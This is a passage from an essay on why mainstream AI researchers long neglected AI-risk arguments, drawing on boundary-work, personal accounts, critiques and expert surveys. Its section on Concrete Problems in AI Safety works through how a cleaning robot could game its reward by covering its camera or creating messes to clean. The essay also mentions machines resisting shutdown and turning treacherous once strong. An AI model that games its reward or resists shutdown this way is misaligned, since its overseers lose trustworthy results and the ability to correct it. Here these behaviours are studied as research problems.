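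Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. When his rivals were clergymen, Tyndall described science as useful and based on observable facts. When they were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to scientists, he described it as theoretical and said that, like Homer's *Iliad*, it did not need practical uses. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty. Science has both sides, and Tyndall emphasised whichever one distinguished it from the rival he faced.

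AI researchers had a similar choice about how to describe their field. In the 1960s Simon and Newell had presented AI as a route to human-level machines. In January 2017 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon described it very differently. According to Slashdot's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, they traced the alarm about AI to predictions about AGI, "one small area of research within AI", which they thought was more visible than its size and success warranted. This description fairly reflected most researchers' daily work, but it also treated the founders' main ambition, and the warnings about it, as marginal to the field.

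Science fiction gave researchers an easy way to mark where serious research ended. The 2009 AAAI panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. A researcher who took up AI risk after that risked being grouped with the novelists.

However, scientists also use boundary-work to keep out ideas that are false. Gieryn describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh excluded phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged George Combe, the city's leading phrenologist, to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already declared their contempt for it and could not judge fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo. Combe did not get the university chair he wanted,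 and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section.

Combe sounds a lot like someone complaining about AI researchers in 2015, and he was wrong. But Hamilton, besides asking for credentials, ran experiments on Combe's claim that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men, and found the opposite. Mainstream researchers had done very little work of that kind on AI risk before 2014. Without such work, the fact that a claim comes from outside the field is poor evidence against it, especially if the field's boundary can move. Gieryn examined centuries of such disputes in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else.

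### Reasons not to think ill of one's own work

Yampolskiy argues that researchers have a conflict of interest. Their careers, funding, prestige and stock options depend on AI developing without obstruction, so they find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He also quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, as saying that a technology that could outperform people threatens their sense of self-worth, which gives them a reason to reject information about it. Yampolskiy's one piece of direct evidence is his report that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, because they were concerned about its effect on AI's development and funding.

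His comparison with tobacco and oil companies is unfair. By his own account, those companies knew their products were dangerous, and he offers no evidence that AI researchers were hiding similar knowledge. The timing also doesn't fit an explanation based on money. An academic working on handwriting recognition in 1998 did not stand to make a fortune from AGI. If money had been the main cause of the silence, researchers should have discussed the risk even less after 2012, when the large salaries and stock options came, but they began to discuss it more.

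This kind of self-interest also requires researchers to have some belief that their field will succeed. A researcher who thinks human-level machines are centuries away has no reason to avoid thinking about what they would do. The motive therefore fits optimists best, such as Simon in 1960 or the leaders of deep learning after 2012. Krueger thinks it affected the deep learning leaders. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had spent years as underdogs, and their method had just started to succeed. Asking whether its success was a bad thing would have spoiled their enjoyment of it.

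### Assuming that somebody had checked

Before he entered the field, Krueger knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he set it aside because he assumed researchers must have an answer. That is a sensible assumption for an outsider, and it is safe as long as someone in the field has examined the argument. Researchers can make the same assumption about each other, as some did when they told interviewers that others were handling the problem.

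A thousand researchers may be silent about an argument because few or none of them have examined it, though outsiders can easily take their silence for considered judgement. Suppose each researcher has a one in a thousand chance of ever examining the argument properly. On average one will, but there is a 37% chance that nobody does, and an outsider can't tell the two cases apart. If people also avoid the subject for fear of looking foolish, the problem gets worse, because they never find out that nobody has checked.

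### A student in Montreal

Krueger gives the fullest first-hand account of this in his newsletter, The Real AI. In late 2012, while thinking of giving up on a career in music, he watched Hinton's online course on neural networks. Three years earlier, at a summer programme in neuroscience, he had heard the conventional wisdom that such networks "don't work". The course persuaded him that they did, and that human-level AI was perhaps a couple of decades away instead of a century.

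In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the best places in the world for deep learning. He expected the experts there to have good reasons not to worry about extinction, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. He found that a few were looking forward to it, but most had not thought about it.

Krueger kept quiet at first because he was unsure how people would react. The first conversation he remembers took place over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. He said it would probably "eat the earth", and that things were hard to predict after that. Everyone looked at him as though he were crazy, and they seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

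The real argument began after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns in the press. He posted the interview to the group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI research priorities from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He pointed out that the document behind the letter described the unsolved technical problem of building an AI system that pursues goals but does not resist being switched off.

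The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger recalls Bengio saying around that time that people worried because they "read too much science fiction", and arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. Bengio has since changed his mind and now campaigns on the risk. Krueger writes that over the following years, almost everyone he raised the subject with mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

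This supports the status explanation less clearly than Krueger suggests. His own early silence is good evidence that a newcomer could feel the subject was risky, and so is the ridicule. But the head of a leading laboratory wrote eleven messages on the subject in a thread with a master's student, and people don't usually discuss a taboo so openly. And if most of his colleagues had never thought about extinction, they were not hiding a concern to protect their careers. The past could still have shaped them indirectly, more through habit than fear, since students whose teachers never raise a question may not think to ask it.

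Krueger is also a party to the dispute. He later initiated a public statement on extinction risk that leading AI researchers signed, and he considers the other side's arguments poor. He is writing about a decade after the events and admits that he does not remember the conversation over drinks very well. He reproduces his own email from the time, which deserves more trust than his recollections, but he does not reproduce the replies. Someone else on the mailing list might remember the 45 messages from people other than Krueger as perfectly civil.

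In the same email, Krueger said he thought the Future of Life Institute's document lacked urgency, and guessed that its drafters had held back on purpose "to gain wider support". If so, people worried about AI risk were also careful about how they looked.

### An insult in print

In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of AAAI, distinguished members of the AI association, when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 answers, a response rate of 41%. A quarter said never, and 67.5% said in more than 25 years. Etzioni combined the two groups, called superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and presented the result in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts saw no threat.

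He also printed some of the Fellows' comments. One anonymous Fellow, whom BioEdge quotes, called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to describe him as "the 'Donald Trump' of AI".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni was attacking Bostrom personally and had not addressed the core argument of Bostrom's book. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had treated that answer as a sign that Russell was not worried. In his response that November, Etzioni wrote that he should not have quoted the comparison with Trump. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

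One rude remark among 80 replies is weak evidence about the field. It matters more that Etzioni, a prominent researcher writing for a general audience, at first thought it worth printing. The insult also contained an argument. The Fellow said that the job of Bostrom's institute was to find existential threats and that Bostrom saw them everywhere, which implies that people will find dangers if their salaries depend on it.

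### The same charge against the worried

Other critics have made that case at length and more politely. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people worried about AI as one community held together by web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career on the community's advice, and then judge new research by what its forums recommend. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also helped. In 2022 he paid for many of the community's projects through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members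 may come to think too much alike.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI and the fear of it both come from a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They also argue that talk of a distant utopia or apocalypse helps adherents of these ideologies avoid responsibility for present harms.

People who worry about AI risk also do boundary-work, by restricting who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy lists "wrong experts" among the causes of scepticism, meaning AI researchers who do not specialise in AI safety. He says an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. His criterion excludes nearly every mainstream researcher, just as the phrase "actual AI researchers" excludes Bostrom.

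Some supporters also avoid answering an argument by questioning the motives behind it. In *Etzioni*, an online forum thread about Etzioni's views, one commenter decided that his position "must be motivated cognition", since no smart person could hold it without an enormous blind spot. Another participant mentioned that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety. Etzioni disagreed after thinking about the area for twenty years.

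Someone's motives are a reason to give less weight to their word, but not to reject an argument that anyone can check. If a reader knows only that AI researchers are unworried, it matters that their funding depends on AI. Once those researchers give reasons, the reader can evaluate them directly. The same applies to people who worry about AI risk, since a grant from Bankman-Fried does not make their argument for instrumental convergence false.

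The two sides' incentives also changed over time. Good and Wiener had little to gain from their warnings, and the Singularity Institute was small and obscure, though its members could win one another's admiration. After 2015 there were grants, jobs and conferences for people who worked on AI risk. The charge that self-interest motivated the worried is therefore much stronger for recent years than for the period of neglect. Speaking up also hurt a researcher's reputation most in that earlier period.

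### Telling status from honest disagreement

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons people give in public by using a group of language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and their premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions. Optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts and differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed on the state of the technology, but disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

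Honest disagreement would look like this, but so would a dispute driven by status, because people are unlikely to admit on a podcast that a subject embarrasses them. Koçak and her co-authors accept that the reasons people give for an opinion may not be the ones that led them to it. The speakers they studied had also chosen to discuss AI in public, long after the years of neglect.

A gap between private and public opinion would be better evidence, since honest sceptics should say the same thing in both settings. There are some signs of such a gap. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) repeats a story from a talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. A postdoc had hidden his study of the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Russell has said that senior researchers who had never expressed concern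 in public told him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously.

The postdoc's story reached the blog second-hand at best, and people who agree with Russell are more likely to confide in him. An event can also distort opinion in the other direction. At the same conference, prestigious speakers called for an end to the taboo, the audience applauded, and people talked about the lucrative grants they had received. Slate Star Codex concluded that this created a shared belief that everyone valued alignment research, whether or not they did. Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems because nobody gains or loses standing by answering them.

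The 2009 AAAI panel is an easier case to check. David McAllester, a machine learning professor, chaired its subgroup on long-term control. He has said that machines will inevitably design better versions of themselves, and has called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The panel's sceptical summary does not indicate that he expected an intelligence explosion. McAllester discussed the subject openly, with a newspaper and on his blog, but a reader of the summary would have thought the experts more united than they were.

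Another test is whether researchers judged speculation about AI's distant benefits and dangers by the same standard. If they called the dangers science fiction because nobody could test them, but put equally untestable benefits in grant proposals, a lack of evidence doesn't explain the difference. Nobody seems to have made this comparison systematically, although it could be done with old proposals and press releases.

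Krueger's later experience comes closest to a test of whether fear of ridicule kept researchers quiet. By 2016 the subject was becoming respectable, with a technical paper on concrete safety problems and a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and ridicule became less common. If fear of it had been the main reason for the silence, many researchers should now have admitted to being worried. Instead, Krueger met polite indifference. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say "That's cool" and describe some work on computer vision. When he asked whether they worried about destroying the world, they said not really, and that they mostly thought about their own research. He felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs it is kinder not to discuss. Some may still have been protecting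 their reputations, but most seem never to have considered the question part of their job.

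## The case that the arguments were badly put

Krueger told strangers at conferences that AI might kill everyone, but he didn't connect this to the subjects they worked on, such as computer vision. People who blame presentation for the neglect think the early writers left out the same connection. On this view, their descriptions of the danger gave researchers no reason to link it to their own work, and few ways to work on it if they did.

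### What a researcher would have found

A machine learning researcher who looked into AI risk in 2012 would have found a few pages in Russell and Norvig's textbook, some book chapters, papers from the small AGI conferences and many blog posts. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, said Yudkowsky's essays were the main source of the arguments until Bostrom's book appeared.

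Garfinkel complained that the early writing on AI risk relied on toy examples and "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimization power. In his retelling of the paperclip story, a factory owner finds a superintelligent machine on his doorstep, writes down a goal and feeds it in through a slot. Researchers work in roughly the opposite order. They first choose a goal, or a way of giving feedback, and training then gradually makes the system capable. To them, the story begins with a machine nobody can build, and the mistake happens at a step that isn't part of their work.

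The vocabulary was also an obstacle. The Singularity Institute called a machine with safe goals a "Friendly AI", and its supporters had their own terms for most other things. As late as 2016, a blogger at Econlib who agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" found the related statements "sufficiently jargony" that it was unclear whether to agree with them.

Researchers also lacked problems to work on. In October 2013, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013) recorded a conversation about the institute's strategy. Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute thirteen years earlier, said that one of his next tasks was to write up the subject's unsolved problems, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

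The writing did not put everyone off. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, was one of the few people to work through this material and publish detailed objections. He was not hostile to the subject. GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, although it did not think the Singularity Institute was a good choice for donors. Karnofsky had since read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and spoken at length with the institute's supporters. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012)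 concluded that the institute's case seemed "both wrong and poorly argued".

Karnofsky's first objection was that a Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its machine's goals were safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he thought switching the machine on would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where people prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

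He then distinguished *tools* from *agents*. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have, but a tool shows a person the answer while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in that process would lead it to trick anybody into taking it. Karnofsky thought AGI would probably work like this by default, as nearly all software did, and he found almost nothing from the institute explaining why it would not. Omohundro's 2008 paper didn't answer this objection, because it defined an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them, which was the assumption Karnofsky disputed.

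His last main objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that surpassed people at everything. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, he argued, the world might change so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

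These objections count against the institute's plans more than against the early arguments. Karnofsky agreed that an extremely powerful agent would be dangerous. He thought it more dangerous than the institute did, because he didn't believe careful design would make it safe. A researcher persuaded by his first objection would have had more reason to worry about AI, although his distinction between tools and agents offered a way to avoid the danger.

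Karnofsky thought the institute's arguments were too vague for anyone to refute decisively. He had spent far longer on the material than a busy professor would, but he could not tell how the institute would answer him. Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and generally agreed, saying the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". This is the best direct evidence that presentation was a problem, because it comes from the person responsible for the presentation.

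Karnofsky also said that some supporters dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings, and he felt the institute often blamed other people's poor reasoning when it could have improved its own arguments. He counted its lack of impressive endorsements against it, so even a patient reader was judging partly by status. He changed his mind about the importance of AI risk a few years later.

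### Two men and two kinds of machine

Muehlhauser and Wang had held their dialogue a few weeks before. Wang began by agreeing that, depending on what "AGI" meant, AGI was likely this century and could threaten human existence. They then spent much of their correspondence discussing how to define the term.

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Muehlhauser defined it as the ability to use resources efficiently to achieve goals. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, is supremely intelligent by Muehlhauser's definition but not intelligent at all by Wang's, because it never has to cope with scarcity. Wang thought the institute's conclusions were mostly about machines of this type, which he believed nobody would ever build. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was broader and included Wang's machines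 too. Wang answered that a definition could be so broad that nothing interesting was true of everything it covered.

Wang observed that even a machine with exactly the right goals could do damage through ignorance when it met a new situation, and he gave this as a reason why nobody could guarantee safety. Muehlhauser replied that the more knowledge and resources a machine had, the more confidently people could predict that its actions would serve its goals. Neither man treated ignorance in new situations as a research problem, although four years later "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the field's best-known paper on safety, listed it as one of five.

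Some readers also objected to the tone. Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time, then quoted Yudkowsky's slogan "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" He linked ordinary phrases such as "wrong question" to posts on Less Wrong, the forum where much of Yudkowsky's writing appeared. One commenter called the passage "alienating and potentially condescending", and another thought a professor of AI could be expected to know what a wrong question was, though others found the passage perfectly clear.

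Wang's remark that nobody had bothered to criticise Friendly AI fits Karnofsky's complaint that there was little definite to criticise. But Wang himself understood that the institute wanted to fix a machine's goals in advance, and he rejected the idea because he thought experience would change them. A clearer version of the argument probably wouldn't have convinced him.

### A robot that covers its eyes

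Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley restated part of the worry for machine learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016). The paper covered *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that talk of superintelligence could produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and cited Davis's review of Bostrom as an example of this criticism. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

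"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, using an office cleaning robot as the example for each. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (*negative side effects*), or find an easy way to score well without cleaning (*reward hacking*). Its owners may not have time to check its work often enough (*scalable oversight*). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (*safe exploration*), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (*distributional shift*).

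As an invented example of reward hacking, suppose an office has 10 messes and the robot can clean one a minute. Its designers take away one point each minute for every mess it can see. If it cleans steadily, it loses 10 points in the first minute, 9 in the second and so on, for a total of 55. If it covers its camera at the start, it loses nothing. A system that learns to maximize its score will therefore tend to cover the camera.

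The designers might instead award one point for each mess cleaned. The robot now earns 10 points in the first ten minutes, and then nothing if it keeps the office tidy. But if it can make a mess in one minute and clean it up in the next, it can earn another 235 points by the end of an eight-hour day. They could reward it for using bleach, since cleaning more normally uses more, but then it could pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

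Amodei and colleagues suggested several partial remedies. One is to cap the reward, which removes the attraction of extreme schemes but does nothing about the covered camera. Another is a "trip wire", a loophole that designers leave open on purpose so that they can stop a system that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a very capable system might recognise the trap and cheat in a less obvious way.

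"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments that researchers could start on for each problem. For side effects, it suggested a simple simulated room where an agent has to move a block past vases it hasn't been told to avoid, with a new arrangement every time. For distributional shift, it suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. A speech researcher who had never thought about superintelligence could run that experiment and publish the result.

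The restatement left out a good deal of the early arguments, however.

| Early version | Version in *Concrete Problems* | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|---|
| A machine turns the Earth into paperclips | A robot breaks a vase on its way across a room | Damage in rooms it has not seen before |
| A machine seizes control of its own reward signal ("wireheading") | A robot covers its camera | Whether the office is really clean |
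| A machine resists being switched off | A brief mention in the discussion of side effects | No experiment in the list |
| An intelligence explosion | None of the five problems | Nothing |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly restates the last of the five premises, that intended goals are hard to specify. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". A researcher could accept everything in the paper and still think it was silly to worry about human extinction.

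### What happened next

The paper was well received. A machine learning conference held a workshop on AI safety that year. Sodhani (2018) still called the paper one of the most important pieces on the subject, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called it a landmark and used its list. The cleaning robot appears again in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Researchers also built *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated environments. In one of them, the task is to reach a destination without doing anything irreversible.

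Most of this praise comes from people who already cared about safety, and Sodhani was writing for the Future of Life Institute. The course notes in Simon Fraser University's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* are better evidence about ordinary computer science teaching. They introduce the paperclip story, say that many people find such ideas closer to science fiction than science, then turn to the paper for "real safety problems" in existing systems. Better presentation had brought AI safety into a university course, but partly by contrasting the paper's problems with the original argument.

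The number of jobs in the field grew more slowly than the paper's reputation. In 2018 Garfinkel estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on technical safety or governance with the very long term in mind.

The episode is a weak test of whether presentation caused the neglect, because too much else was changing. Deep learning was advancing quickly, and AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players three months before the paper appeared. Its co-authors worked at prestigious institutions, and they thanked Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean, all well known in the field, for feedback or discussions. Funding had also become available, including a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme that supported one co-author, Paul Christiano. Any of these could have made researchers more receptive.

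Amodei and colleagues suggested a different possible reason for the earlier neglect. They wrote that side effects are more likely in complicated environments, and that perhaps only a fairly advanced system could exploit its reward function in ways that do real harm. If this explains the neglect, researchers mostly ignored these problems because their systems were too simple to have them, which is closer to sound judgement.

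But some of the evidence was available much earlier. The paper cites a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary program was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. Someone could have written a paper on reward hacking based on that result in 2003, without waiting for deep learning or mentioning superintelligence.

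The reception of the 1994 paper that Etzioni co-wrote suggests that researchers would not have paid attention even if the arguments had been put better. "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" called on the field to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans, and discussed the problem in terms of planning, then a central subject in AI. It had a respectable technical framing and was written by mainstream researchers, but it did not start a field of research.

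Deep learning researchers dismissed Russell despite his credentials and technical framing, which is harder to explain by poor presentation. A defender of that explanation could fairly reply that he made a general argument in talks and articles, without experiments for them to run. But this means researchers needed both clear technical language and a problem they could turn into a paper, preferably from people they already respected.

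### Better wording or a different argument

Some of Garfinkel's criticisms were about the premises of the arguments, and clearer writing would not have answered them. He doubted that a single system would suddenly leap ahead of all the others. He also questioned whether it would be so hard to teach machines what people want, since machine learning already handled tasks that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter. That is a good objection to the idea that people must write human values down as a formula, but it is less reassuring about a trained system that behaves well only under the conditions in which people tested it.

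Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how much of the case in Bostrom's book depended on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. The jump would give that system a decisive advantage over everyone else and prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which a machine behaves well until it is too strong to stop. Adamczewski found that newer arguments often didn't depend on the jump. Christiano and Katja Grace, for instance, argued that as badly aligned systems spread through the economy, human values could gradually lose control of the future. Others worried about misuse or war rather than alignment. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

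At a conference on AI safety in 2019, Richard Ngo was struck by how many reasons people gave for being there. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he distinguished six arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others. The original one, from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, was that a superintelligence would pursue a badly chosen goal to an extreme. Another was that people might not be able to give a machine the goal they wanted even if they could state it perfectly, much as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans care about many other things. A third was that no human could be trusted with absolute power, even if the machine were perfectly obedient.

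Ngo and Garfinkel both saw this as a warning sign, because people who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may have wanted the conclusion all along. Ngo also cautioned against making too much of this, since people in the 1930s would have been right to worry about nuclear weapons even if their reasons had varied just as widely. They might have feared deliberate use, accidents, political instability or a chain reaction much larger than anyone expected.

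Wei Dai, who had been in these discussions since the early days, objected that several of the supposedly new arguments were old. He thought people had perhaps written them up less clearly, or stressed them less, than the argument about maximising a goal. Ngo accepted that some of the shift might be a change of emphasis, but suspected that newcomers had brought different views and that some of the original proponents had changed their minds. He later decided that several of his six arguments were aspects of one core argument, about humans becoming the second most intelligent species.

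If Dai is right, the early writers made a more serious mistake in presenting their case than using too much jargon. They emphasized most the version that depended on a sudden jump, and left versions that didn't in scattered posts. A researcher who read the prominent version and doubted the jump had found a real weakness and showed sound judgement, but that doubt was no reason to ignore the other versions.

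In the online question-and-answer session *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said that in the years just after Bostrom's book, people worried about AI should have put more effort into criticising the classic arguments and restating them for machine learning. He saw no clear reason why Christiano's influential 2018 essay against a sudden jump could not have appeared in the mid-2000s. The economist Robin Hanson and Grace had published good critiques more than a decade earlier. Another participant doubted that individuals had changed their minds much, and thought people with different views had simply joined.

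Mainstream researchers were well placed to make these criticisms but made few of them. Garfinkel and Adamczewski, who did make them, both worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”* suggests that critics such as Ng and LeCun found the arguments so obviously wrong that they saw no point in doing more than saying so. A detailed rebuttal in 2005 would have shown the early writers which parts of their case researchers rejected and which parts researchers had simply not understood.

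## What surveys show researchers believed

Surveys are the best record of what mainstream researchers privately thought about AI risk. A researcher who saw no point in rebutting Bostrom might still fill in a short, anonymous questionnaire, without fear of being mocked for the answers. But most of the surveys date from after 2008, so they cover only the last few years of the neglect.

### Two polls, forty years apart

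In 1972, Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, polled British and American computer scientists, who gave cautious forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive. Their forecasts don't show whether they feared such machines.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a questionnaire sent to experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence" and superintelligence. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Respondents saw about a one in three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

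The one-in-three figure combines bad and extremely bad outcomes, so it does not show how likely respondents thought extinction was.

### A poll about dates

Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's samples and polled AAAI Fellows in 2016 to get a better one. It was better in one respect, because the Fellows are a distinguished group with no special interest in AGI. But his only question was when they thought the field would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, and only 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years.

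Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked the Fellows about risk, so he had no basis for reporting that they saw no threat. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey did not expect even odds of high-level machine intelligence until the 2040s, with superintelligence coming later. Someone with those expectations could easily have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, whether they thought the chance of catastrophe was zero or 50%.

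Etzioni's poll is better evidence about timing. A quarter of the Fellows said "never", which rejects the first premise of the early arguments, and only a handful expected superintelligence within a generation. The poll refutes any 2016 claim that the field thought superintelligence was imminent, but Bostrom had not claimed that.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began a longer series of surveys in the same year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first. In 2016 and 2022 the team wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two big machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more leading venues. It received 738 replies in 2022, a response rate of 17%, and 2,778 in 2023, or 15%. The rate in 2016 was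 somewhat higher.

For the main question about danger, the team told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. The team defined this as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

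| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2022, 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, 38% did, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. One would not expect this drop if researchers were repeating what they read in the news, because ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI came out between the two surveys.

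In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A typical respondent thought advanced AI would probably go well but had perhaps a one in twenty chance of ending in disaster.

Grace and her colleagues also asked respondents about a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable machine may carry out a request to the letter and still not do what the person wanted. In 2023, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. Respondents in 2016 had rated it less important, less urgent and less difficult. But even the 2023 respondents did not generally consider working on it a better use of time than other work.

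This result probably helps explain the neglect more than any other in the series. It is close to Ng's view when he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but the respondents took the problem more seriously than his joke suggests. Each person could reasonably give this answer, but if everyone does, nobody works on the problem.

The respondents were less dismissive of the intelligence explosion than the AAAI panel of 2009 had been. Grace and colleagues described to them the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In all three surveys, the median answer was that this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the same population gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human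 level. Either many respondents thought faster progress would still take a while to produce such machines, or they found the argument less plausible when they had to put a number on its consequences.

### How much the wording matters

Respondents' answers changed a good deal with the phrasing of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of their 2023 respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half in what year it would reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied even odds in 34 years and the second group's in 17. When the team asked when all occupations would be automated, instead of all tasks, the date for even odds moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right.

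In 2023, each respondent received the question about five outcomes and one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and time limit | Replies | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
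| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Headlines that use the mean therefore overstate how worried the typical researcher was.

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The narrower event cannot be more likely, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and many chose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Naming a specific cause may also have made the event easier to imagine. Either way, these figures are not reliable to within a factor of two.

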